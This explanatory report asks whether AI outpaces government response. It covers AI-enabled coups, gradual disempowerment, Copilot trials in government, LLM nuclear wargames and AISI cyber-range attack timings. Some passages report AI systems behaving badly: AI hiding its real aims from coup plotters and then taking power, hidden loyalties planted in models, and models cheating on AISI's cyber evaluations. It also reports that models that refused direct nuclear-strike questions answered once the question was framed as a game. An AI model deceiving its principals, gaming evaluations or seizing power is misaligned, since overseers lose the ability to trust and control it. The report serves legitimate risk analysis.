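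The remaining danger is that a few people have exclusive access to the most powerful AI. An AI system can work all 8,760 hours of the year, while the average American works about 1,800. If it also thinks ten times as fast as a person, it does more than a month of a person's work every day. A group with millions of such systems could plan, hack and design weapons far faster than the officials responsible for stopping it, who might not know the systems existed.

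Access could narrow because the cost of frontier models is rising about 2.5-fold a year and because AI companies may restrict dangerous capabilities to a few senior staff. But better algorithms keep making any given level of performance cheaper to reach. If computing prices stayed the same, training that cost $1 billion this year would cost about $330 million next year and $110 million the year after. Fewer companies can therefore afford to stay at the frontier, but others can reach the same performance a year or two later.

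A coup can succeed with very few soldiers. 80,000 Hours cites one in Dahomey, now Benin, where 60 troops overthrew the president in 1967, and one in Ghana in 1981 that took only ten soldiers. Such plots succeed when the rest of the army stays out of them because it fears bloodshed, is confused or believes the plotters have already won. AI could help create that confusion. Yet coups almost never happen in mature democracies, even though most of them have far more than 60 soldiers. The number of armed people matters less than whether they would take part. Soldiers' unwillingness to join a coup protects these democracies, and replacing soldiers with obedient machines would remove that protection.

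An army of fully autonomous weapons is still some way off. 80,000 Hours cites forecasters who gave a 30% chance that a G20 country will have even one fully autonomous lethal weapon system in service by 2030.

### What each actor would still need

To hold power over a country, any actor with better AI would also need force, money, some legal cover and people or machines that obey.

| Needed besides better AI | Developer | Hostile actor | Head of government or agency |
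|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Has none, and would have to build it secretly or subvert the army's machines | Can do damage but seldom hold territory, unless it is a foreign state | Already commands it, within legal limits |
| Money | Has large revenues, which a state can tax or freeze | Criminals have little; foreign states have plenty | Has a public budget, usually with a legislature's approval |
| Legal cover | Has property and contract rights until it breaks the law | Has none in the target country | Could get it from emergency powers or friendly courts |
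| Obedience | Staff can resign or report wrongdoing | People comply only under threat | Soldiers and officials can refuse |

A developer is likely to have the best AI, but it has no army. The state can arrest its executives, freeze its accounts, stop its chips at the border or cut the electricity to its data centres. A developer could overcome these powers only by acting before the state noticed, which is why the coup scenarios rely heavily on secrecy. Hidden loyalties and hacking would let it use weapons that the army already owns. Building new weapons would take factories, which are harder to hide than software.

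A company could instead try to become too rich to control. 80,000 Hours points out that Walmart, the largest company by revenue, has revenue equal to only about 0.6% of world output. A company of that size that doubled every year relative to the rest of the economy would need more than seven years to reach half of world output, and would have to keep its monopoly throughout. Governments would see this coming and could pass seven annual budgets in that time, so slow decisions alone would not explain a failure to respond.

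Most criminal groups get powerful models late, once someone has released or stolen them. These groups can then shut down a hospital or demand a ransom, but they cannot make a country's courts and tax offices work for them, so their power lasts only as long as the threat does. Their attacks may shift power more through the responses they provoke, for example if a frightened government takes emergency powers or a ministry comes to depend on one AI company for protection.

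A hostile foreign state has far more resources, including its own army and budget, and it may be able to get access to the best models before their release. Forethought thinks it likely that rival powers will have a few insiders in each other's leading AI projects, who could steal a model or plant a hidden loyalty in it.

A head of government is closest to lasting power because the office already brings force, money and legal authority. The checks on abuse are that soldiers and officials may refuse an illegal order, courts may forbid it and parliament may object. AI that is openly loyal to the leader would remove the first check. The leader would not need to be ahead of any AI company, and could demand access to the best models on grounds of national security. State control of the army and the law is therefore a good reason to doubt that a developer could take over, but hardly a reason to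 doubt that a head of government could.

Replacing soldiers and officials with machines would take time, and much of it would happen in public. A legislature could hold hearings on the purchase of a robot army and refuse to fund it. The danger is greatest in a war or another crisis, when the same purchase might go through in weeks with little scrutiny. AI loyal to a government could also enter the civil service before robot soldiers are deployed, and help that government watch or censor its opponents or find weak points in the constitution.

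### Losing control without a coup

Hadshar also wrote the 80,000 Hours profile, so the two are not independent support for the coup scenarios, but she looks at more than coups. She argues that today's checks and balances suit a world that depends on human labour and where nobody is vastly more capable than everyone else. Elections might continue but come too rarely to influence events. If AI capability doubled every four months, it would double 12 times in a four-year term.

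Hadshar also considers "epistemic interference", which is anything that makes it harder for people to understand what is happening and act together. AI companies or governments could keep their progress secret. Officials and voters might rely on AI advisers that subtly favour the company that made them, even if nobody intended the bias. Governments would then take longer to detect a problem, because an authority that relies on an AI company's own models for information about that company may not realise it needs to respond. Hadshar says this is the least studied of her mechanisms and probably would not concentrate power to an extreme degree by itself.

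*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could lose control of its future without a coup, a sudden jump in capability or anybody planning to take power. Its central argument is that economic change could weaken governments' reasons to care what citizens want. Governments serve their citizens partly because citizens vote, but also because they need citizens to work, pay taxes, serve in the army and run the administration. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has existed in every society so far.

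AI could make states less dependent on their citizens. If AI produced most of the wealth, governments would rely on taxes from AI companies and have less to gain from educated, healthy workers. Automated police and armies would not sympathise with protesters. If AI drafted and interpreted the law, citizens might no longer understand it well enough to use it against the state. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that rely on oil revenue, which can often ignore their citizens because they do not need to tax them.

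Power might eventually pass from people to AI systems even if no single actor is ahead. If AI makes decisions faster and better than people, a company that lets it decide will outcompete one that insists on human approval, and governments would face similar pressure from rival states. Winners could then use their money to obtain laws that favour more automation. Competition between developers makes a coup by any one of them harder, but it would speed up this process, so spreading AI widely would not prevent it.

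The weakest point of this argument, as far as response time is concerned, is that the process would be slow enough for governments to respond. Kulveit and colleagues report that about 60% of US output has gone to pay for labour for over a century, so on that measure the change they fear had not begun when they wrote. Norway also complicates the comparison with oil states. It was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that institutions can survive the loss of the economic conditions that helped create them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual scenarios also assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. Voters who lost their jobs or influence might well interrupt it.

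Kulveit and colleagues answer that people would have fewer ways to resist over time. By the time their loss of influence became obvious, strikes might no longer hurt employers, and AI companies might have more influence over politicians than voters did. A government could therefore have decades to respond and still fail to do so, because each year it would have less reason to act.

### The case against decisive advantage

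Critics of the dominance doctrine dispute different steps in its argument. Some accept that superintelligence is coming but think nobody will be able to control it, so the country or company that built it would not be the winner. Amadori and colleagues call this the "extinction doctrine". Others expect AI to replace much human work without giving anyone a weapon that defeats all rivals. On that view, a leading company could become very rich, but other states would keep their armies and nuclear deterrents.

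Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whose essay *The Most Dangerous Fiction* Amadori and colleagues quote, points out that the strong version of the doctrine rests on several assumptions, including that AI will speed up AI research and that the leader can keep or increase its lead indefinitely. He still finds it plausible that AI could at some point allow this, but he objects to treating a possible outcome as something countries should already race for.

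A country that believed its rival was months away from permanent dominance would also have a strong reason to sabotage the project first, and even supporters of the doctrine worry about such last-ditch attacks. Rivals are less likely to wait if the prospect of decisive advantage is more convincing. A country that did win could also face a struggle at home over who controls the winning AI, which people overlook when they treat states as single actors.

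80,000 Hours gives further reasons why power might stay spread out. AI may never become good enough at persuasion or research to give anyone an overwhelming advantage. Existing laws may be adequate, and today's politicians, companies and newspapers will defend their own influence if they can see what is going on. Plotters may also hesitate to stage a coup with AI that they do not fully trust. Forethought replies that an AI could hide its real aims from the plotters too, so the coup might succeed and the AI would then take power from them. Neither organisation puts a number on the overall risk, but 80,000 Hours calls it high enough to be very concerning, though far from guaranteed.

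Wide access to AI would prevent any one group from monopolizing it, but it would also help attackers. Which effect matters more depends on the capability. If every political party has an excellent AI strategist, none of them gains much advantage over the others. But if everyone has an AI that can design a dangerous virus, a single person could use it to cause an outbreak, and other people having the same AI would not stop it.

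## Trials and simulations: whether AI makes officials faster, and what haste does to decisions

The theory that AI will outrun governments assumes that officials will keep making decisions at about their present speed. Some governments have begun to test this assumption by giving civil servants AI tools and asking how much time the tools save. Researchers have also simulated crises, with people or AI models as players, to see how time pressure affects decisions.

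### Minutes saved in the office

In the last three months of 2024, the UK government gave 20,000 civil servants in 12 organisations licences for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that works inside programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams. According to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), users saved an average of 26 minutes a day, which would come to 13 working days a year.

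This figure is based on users' own estimates, not on a comparison with similar staff who worked without Copilot. Towards the end of the trial, 7,115 users answered a survey in which they picked a range for the time they saved each day, from less than five minutes to more than an hour. The average uses the middle of each range and counts "more than an hour" as 60 minutes. About one respondent in six noticed no clear saving, while more than a third reported saving over half an hour.

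Respondents had probably used Copilot more than non-respondents. Only 2% of respondents had never used it, whereas about 20% of all licence holders did not use it in a typical month. If non-respondents saved no time, the average saving would fall from 26 minutes to about nine.

The Department for Business and Trade, one of the 12 organisations, looked more closely. Its report, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), covers 1,000 licences, about 70% of which went to volunteers and the rest to a random sample of staff. For one week in November 2024, the department asked licence holders to record in a diary each task they used Copilot for, how long it took and how long it would have taken without Copilot. About a third returned their diaries. The evaluators counted time as lost if someone threw away what Copilot produced or did a task only because Copilot was available.

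On this stricter count, Copilot still saved a little time on most tasks, especially written ones. But the evaluators found no evidence that the savings had made the department more productive. In a discussion, colleagues without Copilot said they had not noticed any improvement in the work of those who had it, but only six took part, and they could easily have missed a modest gain.

The two evaluations give different results for particular tasks. The government-wide survey reports that Copilot saved nine minutes on communication tasks such as scheduling meetings. In the department's diaries, scheduling took longer with Copilot, although there were only 14 cases. The survey also reports a saving of 19 minutes on making presentations. Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost* reports that the department saved just over seven minutes on slides,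 but that the slides were worse and needed correcting.

The Department for Work and Pensions, which also took part, found a saving of 19 minutes a day among 3,549 staff between October 2024 and March 2025. *Copilot trial* (Markson, 2026) reports that they all had central office jobs and that the trial excluded frontline staff, such as those in jobcentres. The three results are not independent, because both departments were part of the government-wide trial and everyone used the same product at about the same time. AI models have improved a great deal since then, so a trial today might find larger savings.

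### Why a faster draft seldom brings a faster decision

Saving time on a task shortens the response only if somebody else was waiting for that task. Suppose a minister approves emergency measures at a weekly meeting, and an official uses AI to write the paper 24 minutes faster, the saving that the government-wide survey reports for drafting documents. If officials finish their papers at random points in a 37-hour working week, about one paper in 90 will reach an earlier meeting and get a decision a week sooner, while the rest will get theirs no sooner than before. The average saving is still 24 minutes, but an authority facing a single attack will almost certainly gain nothing.

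Writing a paper faster also doesn't speed up a decision that has to wait for slower work by other people. If lawyers working at the same time need three days to check whether the minister has the power to act, the decision will come no sooner if the paper takes half a day to write instead of one day.

| Task | Effect of Copilot | Stage it could shorten | What could still cause delay |
|---|---|---|---|
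| Drafting documents | 24 minutes saved (Government Digital Service) | Decision | Clearance by lawyers and senior officials |
| Making presentations | 19 minutes saved (Government Digital Service); about seven, before corrections (Computing) | Decision | Checking and correcting the slides |
| Searching for information | Over 70% of users agreed that it took less time (Government Digital Service) | Detection and decision | Information that a company or another agency holds |
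| Scheduling meetings | Nine minutes saved (Government Digital Service); slower with AI (Department for Business and Trade) | Notice and decision | The participants' other appointments |

Small savings could matter much more in an office with a backlog. Twenty-six minutes is about 6% of a working day. Suppose a team receives 95 incident reports a month and can handle 100. In the simplest queueing model, where reports arrive at random and some take much longer than others, the average report is finished six days after it arrives. If AI lets the same team handle 106 reports a month, the average falls to less than three days. The delay more than halves because the team's spare capacity more than doubles, from five reports a month to 11. The team would get this benefit only if it spent the saved time on the backlog, but the Department for Business and Trade found no sign of higher output.

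Copilot was least useful for the judgements that make up much of the decision stage. The Government Digital Service found that policy teams had trouble with it when a question was subtle or their sources contained conflicting opinions. Advice to a minister in a crisis usually contains such conflicts. A project manager in the trial said that Copilot could identify trends, but people still needed a deep understanding to decide which risks to escalate. In an emergency, that decision determines how soon the people in charge hear about the problem.

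AI can also save time because people skip their checks when they use it. Users in the Department for Business and Trade noticed false statements in Copilot's output, yet the evaluators found that staff checked its output inconsistently. People sometimes accept a computer's recommendation even when they have evidence against it, a tendency known as automation bias. An official with ten minutes to approve an order has a stronger reason to trust the AI's summary than one with a week. The measured response time would then fall, but the authority might disconnect the wrong network.

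### Buying AI and knowing whether it works

An authority has to buy a tool before the tool can help it respond faster. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 13 AI purchases at four agencies and the 44 contracts and agreements behind them. GAO chose the 13 for variety, so they do not represent all federal purchases. In GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), leaders at the Department of Veterans Affairs say that ordinary federal contracts can take two years to award, including up to a year for approval.

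At the growth rate GAO cites, the computing power used to train notable AI models increases about 28-fold in two years. An agency that takes two years to buy an AI tool may still get a recent model, because most of the contracts GAO reviewed in depth were for services, which vendors can keep updating. But its staff go without the tool for those two years, while a hostile actor can buy access to a new commercial model on the day it comes out.

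Agencies can buy faster, but they may lose some control over what they get. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) wanted AI to help communities plan for disasters. It used an existing contract because a new one would have taken too long, but the existing contract did not let FEMA require the vendor to test the system after the award. The Defense Department wanted quick results from Maven, a system that finds possible targets in satellite and aerial images, so it funded Maven without well-defined requirements. Officials then found that they could not hold vendors to weekly deliverables.

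Maven's managers have since found ways to move quickly while keeping more control. They tested several vendors' systems under small contracts before signing larger ones. They deliver improvements in 90-day cycles and write performance requirements into new contracts.

A contract can also cancel out the time AI saves. FEMA used another AI system to find damaged buildings in aerial photographs, which could have helped relief teams decide where to go first. But FEMA could not share the results with other federal and state bodies because it had not obtained the necessary data rights when it signed the contract. The system also had trouble telling different types of dwelling apart. Officials said in February 2026 that FEMA no longer used it.

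All five agencies whose officials GAO interviewed had too little access to experts such as data scientists and software engineers. One of the purchases was a system to detect unusual network activity for the agency that protects federal networks from attack. Officials there said a shortage of data scientists and cybersecurity experts had delayed work on the purchase. In the water utility example at the start, faster detection helped far more than a faster decision, so this shortage may matter more than the minutes lost to drafting.

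Agencies do not reliably learn from each other's failures. The Department of Veterans Affairs tested a system that searched veterans' survey answers for signs of suicidal thoughts and was meant to alert crisis staff. It could have sped up both detection and notification. The department dropped it in January 2023 because it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify the cost. Staff did not record what they had learned, although the department has several other AI projects on suicide prevention. None of the four agencies that auditors reviewed required staff to record such lessons, and all four accepted the auditors' recommendation to start doing so.

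This lack of expertise also affects the balance of power. Officials at the US standards institute, NIST, told the auditors that well-defined, universal tests for AI do not exist yet. An agency that cannot test a model has to rely on the vendor's claims, so a tool that makes the agency faster can also make it more dependent on the company. One agency acquired a chatbot simply because the vendor of its maintenance software offered to include one. Agencies can still refuse, as the Army did when a vendor wanted about $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year in total, for the AI in a new combat vehicle.

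### Officials in simulated crises

Office trials can't show how officials behave when a wrong decision could start a war. RAND, a US research institute, tries to find out with its "Day After AGI" exercises. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The players act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level officials who advise the president on security, and someone playing the national security adviser leads the discussion. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes each scenario as both an urgent crisis and a sign of where AI is heading.

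Girven, a member of the RAND team, counts 52 two-hour sessions across nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 hours of play in total across all players. On average, that is about 13 players per session and six sessions per scenario. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* that the group ran that scenario four times. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) describe ten exercises in which a virus designed with AI escapes by accident and causes a pandemic. Those exercises had 119 participants, including senior officials.

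These sessions help identify what officials would argue about and which plans or powers they would lack. Like the European exercises, they cannot show how long the government would take to respond, because the organisers supply the news and each session lasts two hours regardless of when or whether the players agree.

These tabletop games also do not show whether a company or an attacker would get ahead of the government, because all the players are on the government's side and the script determines what everyone else does. In other tabletop games, some players act as an AI company or a rival state. A company can then surprise the government, but a player who has never run an AI company may misjudge what one would do.

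Canada tried a longer format in spring 2025, when the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, held a full-day exercise with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. Participants worked through several possible futures for AI and what each would mean for security. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* concludes that governments should immediately start assessing and preparing for the most difficult ones, though it describes its findings as preliminary. People who agree to spend a day on dangerous AI may already take the danger more seriously than their colleagues, so their conclusion is weak evidence about how likely such futures are.

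Exercises may still shorten response time by serving as rehearsals. A minister who has already argued about who can order a data centre to shut down should need less time to settle the question in an emergency. Organisers could test this by giving the same crisis to one group that had rehearsed and another that had not, then timing both. They could measure how haste affects decisions by giving some groups 30 minutes and others two hours.

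### AI models with a deadline

Researchers can run many more simulations when AI models replace human participants. For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself.

In every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action at the same time. The signal did not have to match the action, so the models could bluff. They picked from 30 actions described in words. Payne scored each action from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but the models did not see the scores. The first use of nuclear weapons on the battlefield scored 450, and a threat to attack the enemy's homeland scored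 850. Occasionally, the program replaced the chosen action with a more aggressive one to simulate an accident, and only the side that had the accident knew about it.

Nine games had no explicit deadline, although they stopped after 40 turns at the latest. In the other 12, the scenario set a time limit. The results, leaving out the games that models played against themselves, were very different:

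| Model | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 changed the most. Without a deadline it was cautious, but with one it used nuclear weapons in every game, and the median of its highest scores in each game rose from 175 to 900. Claude's median was about 850 in both conditions. Without a deadline, Claude usually took the initiative by escalating sooner than its opponents were willing to, but with one it could lose the initiative at the last moment. In one game, Claude was far ahead on territory in turn 11 of 12 and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakness. GPT-5.2 then threatened an all-out nuclear strike and won.

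The models often predicted each other well until the deadline was near. They then based their predictions on how the opponent had behaved when it still had time to recover. A government could make the same mistake with a rival state that had been patient for years but now believed it was about to lose its last chance to act.

Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, ranging from a minimal one to surrender, and no model chose any of them in 329 turns. At least one side used nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. The opponent backed down after only about a quarter of nuclear threats and attacks.

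But the games are weaker evidence about haste than they appear from these numbers. A deadline limited the number of turns, not the time or words a model could use on each turn, so the models were not rushed like a tired minister with 20 minutes to decide. Instead, the deadline meant that a losing side knew it was about to lose for good. If defeat and nuclear war are equally final in a game, that side has nothing more to lose by gambling on the last turn. In the real world, a nuclear war is far worse than losing a disputed territory.

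The games with deadlines also used different scenarios. These included fear of a first strike and the survival of a regime, while the games without deadlines were about alliances and shifts in power between states. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effects of the deadline and the scenario, though he thinks the deadline explains most of the change. GPT-5.2 also played mostly against Claude without a deadline and mostly against Gemini with one. Against Claude alone, it lost all three games without a deadline and won all three with one.

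The number of games is small too. If GPT-5.2's six wins had fallen at random among its 12 games, regardless of deadlines, a split at least as uneven as the one in the table would occur about 6% of the time. The accident rule also caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars. The model had chosen actions with scores of 950 and 725, which were extreme but stopped short of all-out war. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and only once.

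### Different advice on different days

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. AI could still affect those decisions by shaping the options and assessments that reach a leader. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested what eight models would recommend in 151 situations written by experts in international relations. They varied the country asking and the description of the danger, and put every version to each model five times, producing about 380,000 answers.

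In the situations about escalation, a model could recommend no escalation, or the threat or use of either conventional or nuclear force. The share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. A ministry that switched from ERNIE to GLM would get nuclear recommendations almost three times as often. The models differed much less on whether a country should try to acquire nuclear weapons, so a test on one kind of question may not reveal how they differ on another.

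A single model also answered the same prompt inconsistently. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts, and at least four agreed for 67%. Two officials who asked the same model the same question could therefore easily get opposite advice. Officials could ask the question many times and compare the answers, which would take an AI system very little time, but an official in a hurry may well ask only once.

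Jensen and colleagues also tested urgent language by adding sentences saying that the country's survival was at risk and that a nuclear strike was one possible response. This made three of the eight models recommend nuclear threats or use more often. The result supports Payne's finding that pressure can change what a model chooses, but suggests that the effect depends heavily on the model. Because the added sentences mentioned both the danger and the nuclear option, the test cannot show which had the effect.

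The language of a question can also affect a model's answer. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) put nine models in charge of an invented country that competes with a neighbour for a resource. Each model made one decision, in the tenth round, after the same sequence of events, and only the language varied. According to a summary by Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

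In the same experiment, several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when the researchers asked them directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. All nine answered once the researchers presented the decision as a move in an academic game. This is a problem for all such simulations, because they may show what models do when they treat a war as a game. A model advising a real government might answer differently or refuse.

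There is less evidence on whether people would do better. Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues, who gave language models and national security experts the same scenario of a crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and more easily swayed by changes in how the situation was described. Newer models have since replaced those in that study and all three in Payne's.

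A government might also leave people out of a decision on purpose. Payne describes survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), which suggest that people may find a nuclear threat more credible if an automated system is behind it, because nobody can then change their mind at the last minute. This gives a state a reason to give up human control even if its officials could decide in time, but doing so would remove the chance to correct a false alarm.

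### Where the trials and the simulations disagree

The office trials and the simulations give different impressions of how well AI handles difficult judgements. British policy staff found that Copilot struggled with conflicting opinions. Payne's models tracked an opponent's bluffs, compared its words with its actions and often guessed its next move. The models in his games were mostly newer, which may explain part of the difference. The standards also differed, since civil servants have to answer for a bad briefing and a simulated war has no real consequences. A model can produce a convincing analysis and still recommend something no sensible government would do.

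In the office trials, every minute saved counts in AI's favour, and 82% of users in the government-wide trial did not want to go back to working without Copilot. But in a crisis, some of the slow parts of government are there to prevent mistakes. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, President Kennedy's advisers spent 43 hours in recorded meetings, longer than the whole crisis would last in MacAskill and Moorhouse's compressed version. Payne's models produced three times as many words of reasoning as those advisers did, and never offered a concession. AI can generate arguments much faster than a committee can, but committee members also need time to hear objections and change their minds.

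The theory most needs a study that times officials handling the same emergency with and without AI, and none of these studies did that. The office trials suggest that the assistants of late 2024 would not have changed the outcome of many emergencies. In the water utility example, the authority needed 18 days and had 12. Users in the trials estimated that AI saved them 26 minutes a day, or about 6% of their working time. If it shortened every stage by that much, the response would still take about 17 days. To act in time, the authority would have to cut its response time by more than a third.

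## Measurements: the speed of AI-assisted cyber attack and defence

Cyber security offers the best measurements of whether AI shortens the decision window faster than authorities shorten their response. Evaluators can time how long an AI model takes to break into a test network. For defence, software companies publish the dates of their security fixes, researchers measure how long organisations take to install the fixes, and some governments set deadlines in days.

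A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use to break into a system or damage it. An exploit is a program or method that uses the flaw, and a patch is an update that repairs it. The time to exploit is the number of days from the release of the patch to the first known attack using the flaw. If the attack comes first, the number is negative and the flaw is called a zero-day, because defenders had no days to prepare.

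### How quickly AI attackers improve

The four-month doubling time in the comparison with the AI Act came from METR's software tasks. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* also gives results for cyber tasks developed by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Each task requires a model to find and use a weakness in a small, self-contained system. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It then calculated each model's time horizon at 80% success, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

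In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it estimated that the doubling time since late 2024 was 4.7 months. In a year, the horizon would become 2.8 times as long at the first rate and 5.9 times as long at the second. Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell whether they were the start of a faster trend or a single jump.

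Leaving out any one model moves the 4.7-month figure only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Later progress is harder to measure because the tasks have become too easy for the newest models. The longest task would take an expert 12 hours, and only six would take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even though AISI limited it to 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes).

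AISI also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model has to carry out a long attack from start to finish. One, The Last Ones, is a corporate network that takes 32 steps to compromise. Human experts would need about 20 hours to do this, according to The Decoder. Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range so far, has stronger security, and its designers did not plant a route for the attacker to find.

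| Range | Model | Completed runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The newer version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete Cooling Tower. AISI had already tested and reported on an earlier version. A model can therefore become more dangerous without a product launch, and an authority that tests each model only once would miss the change.

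The Zero Energy results, which AISI published in December 2026, also show how long an attack takes. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and cost $168 per run, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for the older GPT-6 Astra. Unlike a time horizon, these are actual durations, so they indicate how long a defender would have to react. An attack at the newer model's median speed that began at 6 p.m. on a Friday would succeed by about 9:20 on Saturday morning, and a security team that worked only office hours would not find out until Monday.

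AISI, whose job is to measure this threat, had spent five months building the range and wrongly predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

A real attack on a well-run organisation would probably be harder. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, and the range had automated protection but nobody watching it or responding to alarms. The range also lacked cloud services, which most organisations now rely on. A configuration error gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI had intended, though Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* notes that they still had no login details. The UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that the test does not show whether a model could evade a capable security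 team. Zero Energy therefore provides an estimate of the decision window but not of the response time.

Other conditions could make attacks easier than in the test. AISI thought better software around the model, a bigger budget or a human helper could improve the model's results. Many real networks are also less secure than Zero Energy. The NCSC considered it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some UK company networks by themselves.

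Irregular, a second evaluator, found a smaller but still large improvement. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests in which the model had to discover unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and neither model solved any in the most difficult group. The perfect score on Zero Energy may therefore reflect that particular network as much as the model's ability. Some passes may also overstate ability, since AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations.

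### How quickly defenders patch

The average time to exploit, as measured by Google, fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. On average, attackers now start exploiting a vulnerability a week before its patch exists. Most of this fall happened before AI agents could carry out much of a cyber attack, so AI can explain only a small part of it.

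Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) concludes that attackers now "routinely" exploit flaws before a patch is out. The average time from patch to exploitation cannot show this, because a few very early attacks can pull it down. Suppose attackers exploit nine flaws five days after the patch and a tenth flaw 115 days before it. The average is −7 days, even though patching within four days would have prevented nine of the ten attacks.

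Earlier research shows that averages can mislead. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) reviews a study by Householder and colleagues of 75,807 vulnerabilities, 3,164 of which had public exploit code. The median time until somebody published the code was two days, but the mean was 91. Charrier and Weiner examined 138 vulnerabilities that became public in 2023 and that attackers had used. They put the average time to exploit at five days, but this average probably excludes the 97 that were zero-days, in which case it is not directly comparable with Google's negative figures. The exact dates are also uncertain because victims and investigators rarely publish the day of the first attack.

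Organisations fix vulnerabilities much more slowly than this. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lists vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. In 2025, organisations fully fixed only 26% of those listed, down from 38% the year before, and the median time for a full fix rose to 43 days. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports these figures, which CISA officials took from Verizon's annual report on data breaches.

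The US government has responded by shortening its patching deadlines. Earlier rules gave federal agencies 15 days to patch systems that can be reached over the internet, and about two weeks to fix any flaw on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, according to Automox, a company that sells patching software. In June 2026, CISA (2026) replaced these rules with a directive that sets deadlines as short as three days. CISA gave as one reason that AI may further shorten the time between a patch's release and the first attack.

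The table combines three average times to exploit with three patching times. All times start from the release of the patch, and "late" means the first attack came before the organisation installed the patch.

| First attack | Patch after 43 days (median for a full fix) | Patch after 15 days (earlier US limit) | Patch after 3 days (shortest new US limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63 days after the patch (2018) | 20 days to spare | 48 days to spare | 60 days to spare |
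| 5 days after the patch (2023) | 38 days late | 10 days late | 2 days to spare |
| 7 days before the patch (2025) | 50 days late | 22 days late | 10 days late |

In the middle row, cutting the patching time from 43 days to three turns failure into success. In the bottom row, even a patch installed on the day of its release would be a week late. The organisation would need other protection, equivalent to stronger glass in Schwartau's jewellery shop, such as keeping the system off the internet or detecting the intruder before serious damage occurs.

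The last column also overstates how well the new directive works. The directive's three-day limit applies to a vulnerability that meets four conditions: outsiders can reach the system, attackers can automate the whole exploit, the exploit gives them control, and somebody has already used it in an attack. Because of the last condition, the three days cannot start until after the first attack. If that attack comes on day five, an agency that uses its full three days will finish on day eight at the earliest, which is three days after the attack rather than the two days before it shown in the column.

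Patching three days late is still much better than patching 38 days late, because the first attack is seldom the worst. In an older study covered by *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bilge and Dumitras examined data from 11 million computers and found 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had used before they became public. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by up to 100,000 times. A patch on day eight would come too late for the first victims but could protect an agency from most of the later attacks.

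CISA's guidance also sets a timetable for the most urgent cases. According to Inside Privacy, an agency should work out within two hours whether it has a problem, patch within 24 hours and start containing any intrusion after six to 24 hours. It should have a full account of what happened within three days. An attacker as fast as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run would finish in the middle of the containment period, even if it started only when the agency did.

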